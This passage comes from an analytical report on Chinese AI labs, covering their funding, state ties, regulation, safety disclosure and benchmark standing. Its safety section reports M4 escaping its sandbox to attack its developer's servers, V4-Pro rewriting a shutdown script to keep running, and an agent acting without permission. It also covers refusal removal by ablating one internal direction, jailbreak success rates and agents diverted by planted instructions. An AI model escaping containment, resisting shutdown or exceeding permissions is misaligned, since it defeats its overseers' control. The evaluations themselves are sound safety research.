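The data has a serious weakness because OpenAlex can mix up researchers who share a name, and many different Chinese names are spelled the same way in the Latin alphabet. Zegart and Johnston list Liang among researchers who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, while Tech Buzz China finds no American or other Western stop in his career. Zegart and Johnston's list of American institutions also includes a children's hospital and a fuel-cell company, where people who build language models are unlikely to work.

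Such mix-ups would make the staff look more international than it is, since one American paper wrongly credited to a researcher removes that person from the China-only group. They would also inflate citation counts by combining several people's work. This weakens Zegart and Johnston's argument that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than the press had assumed. Missing records cause the opposite error, because a recent graduate with one paper will look China-only even after a degree abroad.

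The records appear to be unstable. Both editions identify a "Key Team" of 31 people who appear on every paper. These should be the same people, since anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five. Yet the number with purely Chinese careers fell from 14 to 10 in about a year. A few may have taken posts abroad, but changes in the catalogue could explain the drop just as well.

The broad finding probably holds despite these problems, and other evidence supports it. Tech Buzz China describes DeepSeek's core researchers as entirely China-educated. It also estimates that China trained about 605 AI PhDs in the 2025 cohort, nearly eight times as many as in 2015, and that 79% of such graduates stay. Every Chinese developer benefits from this supply, but DeepSeek relies on it more than most, partly because it is willing to hire people with little experience.

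These ties are not evidence of state control, because China's leading universities are public and nearly every AI developer in the country employs people whose education the state paid for.

### Public research institutes

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit institute founded in 2018 with support from the science ministry and Beijing's city government. In 2021 it presented Wu Dao 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.75 trillion parameters. Tang Jie led the work while Zhipu was still a young company, and Yang Zhilin took part before he founded Moonshot. Few Chinese start-ups could then have paid for an experiment of that size, so the institute gave future founders early practice with very large models.

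BAAI has since moved away from competing with companies on flagship chatbots. It releases BGE, a family of small models that convert text into numbers for search, and FlagOS, software that helps AI programs run on chips from different manufacturers. Both are free to use.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020, trains more models itself. Its Intern series includes Intern-S1, an open-weight model for scientific work that reads both images and text. The laboratory also runs OpenCompass, a platform that many Chinese developers use to test models. It trains doctoral students jointly with universities such as Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. Its first director was Tang Xiao'ou, founder of the AI company SenseTime, where MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, also worked.

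This state support is meant for the whole industry, and most of it is available to any developer. Zhipu has gained more from it than most other developers through Tang's position at BAAI.

### City funds in Zhipu and StepFun

Zhipu took money from funds in five cities in 2025. Global Neighbours' *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* lists a March round of more than 1 billion yuan that included Hangzhou's state funds, as well as 500 million yuan from the Zhuhai Huafa Group, 300 million from Chengdu's high-tech zone and 200 million from Beijing's AI fund. Shanghai state funds then invested $140 million in July, according to Caixin Global's article of the same title (2025).

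These investors had local reasons for buying in. Chengdu's high-tech zone wanted Zhipu to build the first major AI model in Sichuan province. The Beijing Municipal Government later celebrated the company's stock-market listing as a success for the capital in *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026). Cities compete for offices, jobs and prestige, so five of them would find it hard to push one company in a single direction.

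Zhipu also had substantial private funding. According to Digitimes, by spring 2025 it had raised more than 16 billion yuan in about 15 rounds from government funds and technology companies such as Alibaba. Meituan owned about 4.3% of the company before the listing.

Foreigners have also invested. In its listing announcement, Zhipu excluded American buyers, citing the US rule on investment in sensitive Chinese technology. By July 2026, a notice of Zhipu's next share sale allowed large American institutions to take part. The rule exempts publicly traded shares, which may explain the change.

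StepFun relies more on one city, Shanghai. The city's state-owned investment company joined StepFun's funding round in late 2024. City and district funds invested again in a round of more than 5 billion yuan announced in January 2026, alongside Tencent and other private backers.

The best-known outside investors in MiniMax and Moonshot are technology companies. Alibaba and Tencent backed both, and the games company miHoYo invested early in MiniMax. In its 2024 financial year, Alibaba spent about $800 million on a stake of roughly 36% in Moonshot, which later funding rounds have diluted. Tech Buzz China found that Alibaba had backed five of the labs it tracks. A shareholder that sells competing models may pose a greater risk to such start-ups than a small city fund does.

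Moonshot has reportedly completed its last private funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion and plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027 (Kong, 2026, *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*). MiniMax and Zhipu, which are already listed in Hong Kong, have also started the process of listing in mainland China.

### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek's first outside funding round closed at the end of June 2026 and raised about 51 billion yuan at a valuation of nearly 400 billion. According to Kong, the main contributors were Liang himself (about 20 billion), Tencent (10 billion), the battery maker CATL and its funds (5 billion), and NetEase, JD.com, Monolith and IDG Capital (roughly 3 billion each).

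The National AI Industry Investment Fund, which the central government set up in 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, also took part. Its contribution isn't public, but the other known contributions total 47 billion yuan. That leaves about 4 billion for the national fund and any other investors, enough for around 1% of the company at most.

The second round raised $15 billion, about twice as much as the first (Gonzalez, 2026, *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) identified the investors from company registration records. They hold their shares through a joint vehicle that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. Tencent and CATL's funds were again the largest contributors, each providing about 9.6% of the round.

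China Mobile, the largest state-owned telephone company, supplied about 7.7% of the round, or roughly 8 billion yuan, which works out to 1.3% of DeepSeek. An entity under Citic Securities, a broker whose main shareholder is also state-owned, contributed about the same amount, and China Telecom contributed less. Together with the national fund, these investors would own under 5% of the company, although some of the private funds may also include state money.

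Their voting power is probably smaller still. Huxiu's *Deepseek，慌啥子嘛* (2026) explains that the investors in both rounds hold their stakes through partnerships managed by a company that is 99% owned by Liang, and the manager normally casts a partnership's votes. Liang also holds 75.31% of DeepSeek directly and through another entity. If he does control the partnerships' votes, he has more than 92% of the total before counting the first-round partnership.

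The investors may have negotiated other rights in private, such as a veto over a sale or the right to demand their money back. Huxiu notes that regulators examine such terms closely before a mainland listing and expect companies to explain or remove any that could change who controls the company.

### State customers and subsidies

Zhipu has the clearest record of selling to the state. Its listing document lists more than 8,000 institutional customers by June 2025, including public bodies, and describes a system for city transport managers that monitors bus traffic and predicts arrival times.

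Public bodies and state-owned banks often want a model on their own machines, so they have probably become less important to Zhipu as it has moved from on-premise projects to API sales. Some of them may have switched to the API, though, so their share of Zhipu's revenue could have fallen by less than the share from on-premise work.

DeepSeek has many government users who may pay it nothing. After R1 became famous in early 2025, local governments across China installed DeepSeek models for work such as sorting complaints and drafting documents. The weights are free, so a city can install them with help from a cloud company or a local contractor, without signing a contract with DeepSeek.

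Cities also subsidise computing power. In July 2025, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting it. Subsidies with conditions can influence a company more than shares do. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, while those with Nvidia chips didn't qualify. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were among the companies that stood to benefit.

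### Legal duties that bind every developer

A company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China must register it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, under rules that took effect in August 2023. It has to document where its training data came from and test the model's answers.

The national standard for these tests covers political content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, as well as discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. Each set must have at least 500 questions. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video.

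The registration rules don't apply to models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. An American host can therefore run a downloaded Chinese model without registering it. But training a model to pass the Chinese test can make it evasive about Chinese politics wherever it runs.

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when the police or security agencies lawfully request data. Lawyers disagree about how far these duties apply to data held abroad.

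These duties apply to every developer in China, so they don't distinguish one from another. A foreign company worried about them would gain little by choosing MiniMax's API over Zhipu's on the basis of their shareholders. It would protect its data much more by running open weights on its own machines.

### American designations and the companies' replies

The US Commerce Department placed Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025 over alleged work with China's military, according to eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's 'AI Tigers' With Hong Kong IPO*. American companies need a licence to supply technology to anyone on the list. Zhipu strongly objected, saying the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

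The department gave only a general reason and did not describe particular military projects, so outsiders can't judge how strong its evidence was. The listing makes American chips harder for Zhipu to get, but it doesn't stop Americans from using GLM models or buying Zhipu's shares. General export controls also restrict the most advanced chips for all Chinese developers, so it is hard to tell how much the listing added to Zhipu's shortage of machines.

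In March 2025 the department added BAAI to the same list. The institute said it was shocked and asked for the decision to be reversed.

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies", which mainly restricts those companies' business with the American military. It added Tencent and CATL in January 2025. Both said this was a mistake and denied doing military work. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a version that also named Alibaba and Baidu, then quickly withdrew it. Alibaba denied being a military company and threatened legal action.

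In June 2025 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, and that the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese armed forces and defence industry. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions.

Those records are weak evidence that DeepSeek willingly helped the military. Anyone, including an army unit, can download its models, and a contractor can name DeepSeek in a bid without telling the company. Contracts, payments or staff working on military projects would be much stronger evidence, but the official made no such evidence public.

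### From state money to state direction

A state investor can have more power over a company than the size of its stake suggests. In 2021 a state-owned entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. ByteDance says the arrangement concerns only its services in China.

Some of DeepSeek's work since the national fund invested also fits the government's policy of making Chinese companies less dependent on Nvidia. Kong reports that the company released software for running models on Huawei's Ascend chips on 30 September 2026.

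But the timing makes state money an unlikely cause. Tech Buzz China notes that DeepSeek's V4 release showed in April, two months before the first funding round closed, that Ascend chips could run a model of that size. DeepSeek's open licences and its research on long texts predate V4. American export controls also give any Chinese developer, with or without state investors, a good reason to support Huawei.

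The state has also influenced developers in which it had no known stake. According to the *Financial Times*, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei chips after it released R1 in early 2025, when the hedge fund behind it was still its only source of funding. DeepSeek ran into technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training. Beijing later blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, even though Manus had moved to Singapore.

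These cases suggest that state shareholders are not what makes a company obey the government. If anything, they suggest that developers without such shareholders are not independent. The government can use regulation, export rules and informal pressure on any of them.

Yu (2026) offers a more convincing account of the relationship in *China's Approach to AI*, based on the official slogan "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The state plans power stations, data centres and university places, guarantees some demand for Chinese chips, and lets companies compete within its rules. Yu calls this "infrastructural statecraft". This account would explain why developers under the same government could choose such different products and licences. It also allows for firm state direction on a few matters that Beijing cares about, especially chips.

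The investment contracts would be better evidence, because they would show whether the state funds can appoint directors, veto decisions or demand a local office. Comparing similar companies over time would also help. If DeepSeek moved its training to Huawei chips and its models became clearly worse as a result, while a rival without state shareholders stayed with Nvidia, the case that the state directs companies through ownership would be much stronger. If both moved in the same month, regulation would be the more likely cause.

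The prospectus for DeepSeek's planned Shanghai listing may show whether China Mobile is also an important buyer of DeepSeek's models, because companies listing on the mainland have to name their largest customers and describe their dealings with major shareholders.

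## Safety testing and disclosure

Before a developer can register a chatbot in China, the chatbot must pass tests that mostly concern the content of its answers. Tests for dangerous capabilities examine things such as how much a model could help someone break into a company's network or make a toxin, and whether it resists a shutdown. Chinese developers have published few results from such tests. This gap matters more for them than for most American labs because they so often release their models' weights.

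### The safety argument about open weights

A company that hosts its own model can train it to refuse harmful requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, and close the accounts of people who keep making such requests. If it releases the weights, only the refusal training comes with them, and users can undo it. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues compared the internal calculations of 13 open chat models, including several early Qwen models, on harmful and harmless requests. They found that refusal depended mostly on a single pattern in these calculations. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests and lost little of their other ability.

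A developer can also correct or withdraw a hosted model as soon as someone finds a problem, but it can't recall copies of an open model that other people have downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes releasing models in tiers, and making a model open only when credible evidence shows that its developer can reduce the risks.

Open weights have safety benefits too. Arditi and colleagues needed them for their experiment, and outsiders can keep testing an open model long after its developer has turned to other models. Defenders can also use such models. An article on the legal site Lawfare describes a company that ran an open-weight model on its own machines to defend itself against an attack. The company finished in hours work that would usually take days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else.

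Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* reports the argument of Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. This is a good answer to concerns about data going to China, but it doesn't address the risk of a criminal running the model on a private server. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that technical safeguards and new standards could reduce such risks. They may be right, but a safeguard built into the weights has to keep working even when users can change any of those weights.

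Withholding a model protects almost nobody if people can already download one at least as capable, so the case against release is strongest for a model that would be the best open one available. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu keep trying to build such models.

### What the developers publish with a model

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety test results for 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published results for only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had published results by launch day, and the firm found no safety disclosure for 813. Companies may test in private, so these figures are a better measure of how rarely customers could read results before choosing a model than of how much testing companies do.

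DeepSeek explains V4's design in great detail, but the table of contents of the *DeepSeek-V4* paper lists no chapter on safety or dangerous capabilities. The company did publish safety results for R1 in the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* printed in September 2025, eight months after the model's weights were released.

The abstract of Moonshot AI's K3 report covers coding, agents and vision but doesn't mention safety. The K2 report, published a year earlier, has a short section on tests in which Moonshot attacked the model with automated prompts and compared it with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 report gives a score of about 90 out of 100 on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions. Both tests measure how well a model recognises or refuses harmful requests, so a model could do well on them and still be very capable of hacking.

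Alibaba had no technical report ready when it launched Qwen3.8-Max, so customers had nowhere to find safety test results. ByteDance has a new safety department, according to the October issues of *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI. But ByteDance keeps its main models closed, so outsiders depend more on what it chooses to disclose.

MiniMax has been unusually frank about M4. Ma relays its statement that the model broke published cryptographic schemes with no previously known breaks and found many serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source code. M4 also combined weaknesses to escape its sandbox and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, after which the company strengthened its defences. This is plausibly why MiniMax kept some capabilities out of the public version. The statement is also good advertising. Ma gives no test scores and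 doesn't explain how hard it would be for a user to restore the withheld capabilities.

### Commitments and written frameworks

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Each agreed to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and to stop developing or releasing a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed separate commitments through a Chinese industry alliance, promising safety teams, testing and more transparency.

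The safety frameworks pledged at the Seoul summit were due by February 2025. By November 2025, at least 12 companies worldwide had one, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had not published any in June 2026.

The developers had a Chinese framework available to them, published by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI in 2025. It sets two thresholds for each type of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. Developers can put a model below the "yellow line" into routine use with monitoring. If a model crosses that line, they should add protections and control access, and if it crosses the "red line", they should suspend development or use. The laboratory tested recent models and found none above a red line. The framework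 is more specific than the industry commitments, but companies are not required to follow it.

DeepSeek drew on a later version of it in December 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its own risk policy, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 刘 explains that DeepSeek will test every model it plans to open without the filters on its servers, and place it in one of three tiers for each risk:

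| Tier | Capability in that area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Further analysis, strict protections and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Committee approval, and evidence of a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

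The first two tiers depend on what other companies have released. If DeepSeek built the best open model for finding software flaws, the model would be in L2 and need the committee's approval. If Moonshot released a stronger one the week before, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 and no longer need approval, although it would be just as dangerous. DeepSeek could reasonably argue, for a single release, that its model would add little to what attackers already have. But if every developer followed the same rule, each could use the previous release to justify its own.

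The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, law and product. It invites outside experts only when necessary, so the people who approve the company's releases are mostly its own employees.

### Tests by outsiders

DeepSeek had also paid for an outside evaluation. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the August version of V4-Pro with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no power to change or veto the findings.

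It found that V4-Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas it tested. The model could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. The model also beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help with laboratory troubleshooting.

The safeguards were weaker. When Concordia AI adapted its attacks to get around them, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding external filters raised scores by 18 to 47 points, depending on the risk. Without filters, the model rewrote a shutdown script to keep itself running in 40% of relevant cases, compared with 12% with filters. Concordia AI urges caution about the shutdown results because the model often identified the scenario as a test and might behave differently in real use.

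Under DeepSeek's later policy, these capability findings would apparently have put the model in L1. That tier would not reflect the shutdown behaviour, but the behaviour could still count against the model in the safety assessment, because the policy distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do.

Concordia AI ran its tests through an API, so its results don't show what someone could do by downloading and retraining the weights. It published the results on 26 November, 15 weeks after DeepSeek released the weights, so any serious finding would have come too late to keep them private.

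The British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's service and published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 is well behind the best American models at attacking software. But K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

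The simulated network had no active defenders. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so the results don't show that K3's safeguards were worse. However, Moonshot's own service did not block such work. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in late October that Kimi was curbing offensive cyber use, which may have been a response to the results.

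CAISI made a more direct comparison in 2025, when it evaluated DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. With a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safety training, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the American commerce secretary used the evaluation to warn that relying on such models was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI has an interest in the result because it is part of an agency that works to advance American leadership in AI. Its figures still deserve attention because Concordia AI, which DeepSeek paid, found the same kind of weakness in a newer model.

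Developers other than DeepSeek also release models with poor safeguards. Concordia AI tested models from 15 developers in 2025 and summarised the results in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Only OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for safeguards, and a fifth of all models scored below 60.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, grades whole companies instead of single models. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey, with a cutoff of 3 June. Seven experts then graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The table gives the results for the three Chinese companies in the index and, for comparison, Anthropic, which came first.

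| Area | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall score, out of 4.3 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 2.66 |

The Chinese developers scored low, but nationality explains only part of the pattern. Elon Musk's xAI scored 0.65, below Zhipu and Alibaba, and France's Mistral scored lowest, at 0.33.

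Zhipu was the only one of the three to answer the survey, and the reviewers considered it more transparent than its Chinese peers. They credited Alibaba with disclosing more about its models' tendency to misbehave and properly handling an incident in which an agent acted without permission. But they thought all three companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and called it "complete passivity" to leave extreme risks entirely to the government.

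The 0.01 gap between Zhipu and Alibaba is meaningless because the scores are averages of expert opinion. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it can't easily separate poor transparency from poor practice. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which measures the company's politics as much as its care. Moonshot, MiniMax and ByteDance are not in the index. DeepSeek's grade predates both its risk policy and the Concordia AI evaluation, so its framework would probably get more than an F now.

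### What disclosure seems to follow

The four labels are poor predictors of safety disclosure. DeepSeek best fits both "open-source" and "research-led", yet it scored lowest of the three Chinese companies in June and published the most detailed policy in December. Research culture doesn't seem to extend to safety research either. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, but the research groups are concentrated at universities.

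Company size does little to explain the differences, since Alibaba scored no better than Zhipu. A stock-market listing may explain slightly more. Zhipu answered the survey after it listed, MiniMax described M4's dangerous abilities as a listed company, and DeepSeek published its policy while preparing to list. But Alibaba has been listed for years and didn't answer the survey. Prospectuses and annual accounts have to cover risks to investors, but they can leave out most of what a safety researcher would want to know.

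Regulation is a better explanation, at least in the West. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Chinese developers have faced less pressure to publish. China's amended Cybersecurity Law mentions AI risk monitoring but creates no new binding duties for developers, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, runs safety evaluations, but companies register for them by invitation and receive certificates afterwards, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

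That pressure grew during 2026. The American think tank CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging policy in which developers can release basic models freely, frontier models face a security review and the most sensitive models stay in China. MiniMax's decision to offer M4's restricted abilities only to Chinese research institutions looks very much like the last tier.

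The models were also becoming more dangerous over the same months, and a company whose own model has just attacked its servers would be cautious even without a regulator. Timing alone makes it hard to separate this explanation from regulation. ByteDance may offer a better comparison, because it faces the same government but doesn't have to worry about the risks of publicly releasing its best weights. If ByteDance starts publishing dangerous-capability results too, regulation would be the more likely reason.

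DeepSeek's promised V4.1-Pro should be the first large model assessed under the company's new policy. DeepSeek could publish the model's tier and test results before releasing the weights, so that outsiders can check them while there is still time to delay the release.

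## How close Chinese models are to Western ones and who uses them

DeepSeek's new release policy requires it to judge whether a model has caught up with the best closed ones. Outsiders' estimates in 2026 of how far Chinese developers in general trail those models ranged from about six weeks to eight months. Much of that spread comes from the choice of tests and method.

### How a score becomes a lag in months

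A single benchmark, or fixed set of scored tasks, goes out of date quickly because the best models soon solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumes the model will score 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))). A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the slope were 0.2, a model 10 points above the difficulty would score about 88%. Software searches for the values that best fit all the known results, so a model can get an index score without being tested on every benchmark. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

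Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has 151.6 points in Epoch AI's table from May. GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has 153.5. American developers therefore passed K2.6's level between those two releases, which puts K2.6 between five and eight and a half months behind.

The other method uses the trend in top scores to convert the gap into months. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. When K2.6 came out, it was 6.1 points behind the best public American model, GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7. At that rate, 6.1 points is a little over five months' progress.

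Both answers are approximate. The margin of error on Epoch AI's score for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and a score at the top of that range would have beaten GPT-5.4 Pro's. Averages over many models are steadier, and Epoch AI found earlier that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared open models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with Western ones, because most of the best open models are Chinese. They found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January, with an average gap of 8 points. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, so even a single index can give two quite different estimates of the lag.

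### Where the leading models stand

Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026), in *Reasoning is topologically simple*, list ECI scores for 48 open-weight models as of early November. The table below takes the best one from each of five Chinese companies and adds American models from Epoch AI's May table. The score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 comes from a July newsletter article by a pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

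| Model | Developer | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 159.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 2026 | 157.7 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 157.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February 2026 | 156.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | August 2026 | 155.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, August version | DeepSeek | August 2026 | 155.3 |
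| Qwen3.8-Max, September version | Alibaba | September 2026 | 155.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | June 2026 | 146.9 |

Epoch AI recalculates every score when new results arrive, so differences of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful. Every company in the table has since released a newer model.

The best language models from Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba score within 2.3 points of one another, a gap equal to about two months' progress. They are roughly equal in general strength, despite the labs' different labels. MiniMax scores about 8 points below the lowest of the four. This may be partly because it works on media models, and M4 may have narrowed the gap in December.

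Kimi K3 nearly matches GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 4.4 months earlier. In July, scaling01 calculated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months from a lower, preliminary score. The same method gave a lag of only about a month and a half on benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index, because 58% of that index's weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, which suit K3.

K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at release and ranked third, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a paper from Italy's central bank, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). Artificial Analysis has since changed the index. Its *GPT-6 Astra vs. Kimi K3* gives K3 a score of 44 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra 53. K3 also trails Astra in each professional field the firm lists, by 7 points in health and 10 in law.

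DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* that V4-Pro's reasoning trails the best closed models by about 3 to 6 months, placing it ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In April, the American government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). DeepSeek's estimate covers only reasoning, which may explain part of the difference, and both organisations have an interest in the result they reported.

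The smallest estimate of the gap is 2.7%, which Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) takes from Stanford University's AI Index. Converting that percentage into months requires knowing how fast the underlying score rises.

### The gap by field

Chinese models do best in coding, especially where people judge the result by eye. Kimi K3 ranked first in Code Arena's web page test, which is based on human preference, scoring 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. If these points work like chess ratings, people would prefer K3's page to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. K3 also matched Fable 5 at writing fast programs for AI chips.

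K3 is much further behind Western models in advanced mathematics. It solved about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 solved 88% and the older GPT-5.5 about 75%. scaling01 notes that K3 also trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

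Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 answered 46% of factual questions correctly, up from 33% for K2.6. But its hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should decline to answer, rose from 39% to 51%. A lawyer or doctor might reasonably prefer K2.6 for its lower hallucination rate.

How close Chinese models come to Western ones on long agent tasks depends heavily on the test. Taboga reports that K3 came second only to Fable 5 on an Artificial Analysis test of realistic business projects that required spreadsheets, presentations and memos. However, K3 and Qwen3.8-Max passed none of their attempts at the tax work in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*. Tencent's Hy4 Preview passed 1.6%, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1.2% and GLM-5.3 0.4%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 10.8%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. An attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the marking criteria,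 so a model that does most of the work well can still score zero. A client who needs a correct tax return would probably be just as strict.

Chinese models are also well behind in offensive hacking, while in video they have traded first place with American ones.

### Why good scores may not win customers

Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks it chose itself. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work and none tested long texts or advanced mathematics. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would mean the index understates the real gap.

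Customers care about speed and cost as well. K3 produced about 33 tokens a second in Taboga's comparison, less than half the speed of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. K3's output price was half of Sol's, but it used so many tokens that running the Artificial Analysis test set cost only 29% less. GPT-6 Astra has since undercut K3, scoring 46 for $0.82 per task at its lowest effort setting, while K3 at its highest setting scores 44 for $2.00.

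Comparisons of public models also leave out stronger models that American labs have not released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026. Selected outside users got it on 7 April, and the public got the related Fable 5 in June. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI score at 161 and projects that Chinese models will reach that level around March 2027, 11 months after the limited release and just over a year after Anthropic's staff got access. Chinese developers also hold some abilities back, as MiniMax did with M4, so outsiders can't measure the gap between the two countries' best internal models.

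### Downloads of open models

Nobody has a count of everyone who uses Chinese models. Researchers rely on partial measures, and downloads are the most common.

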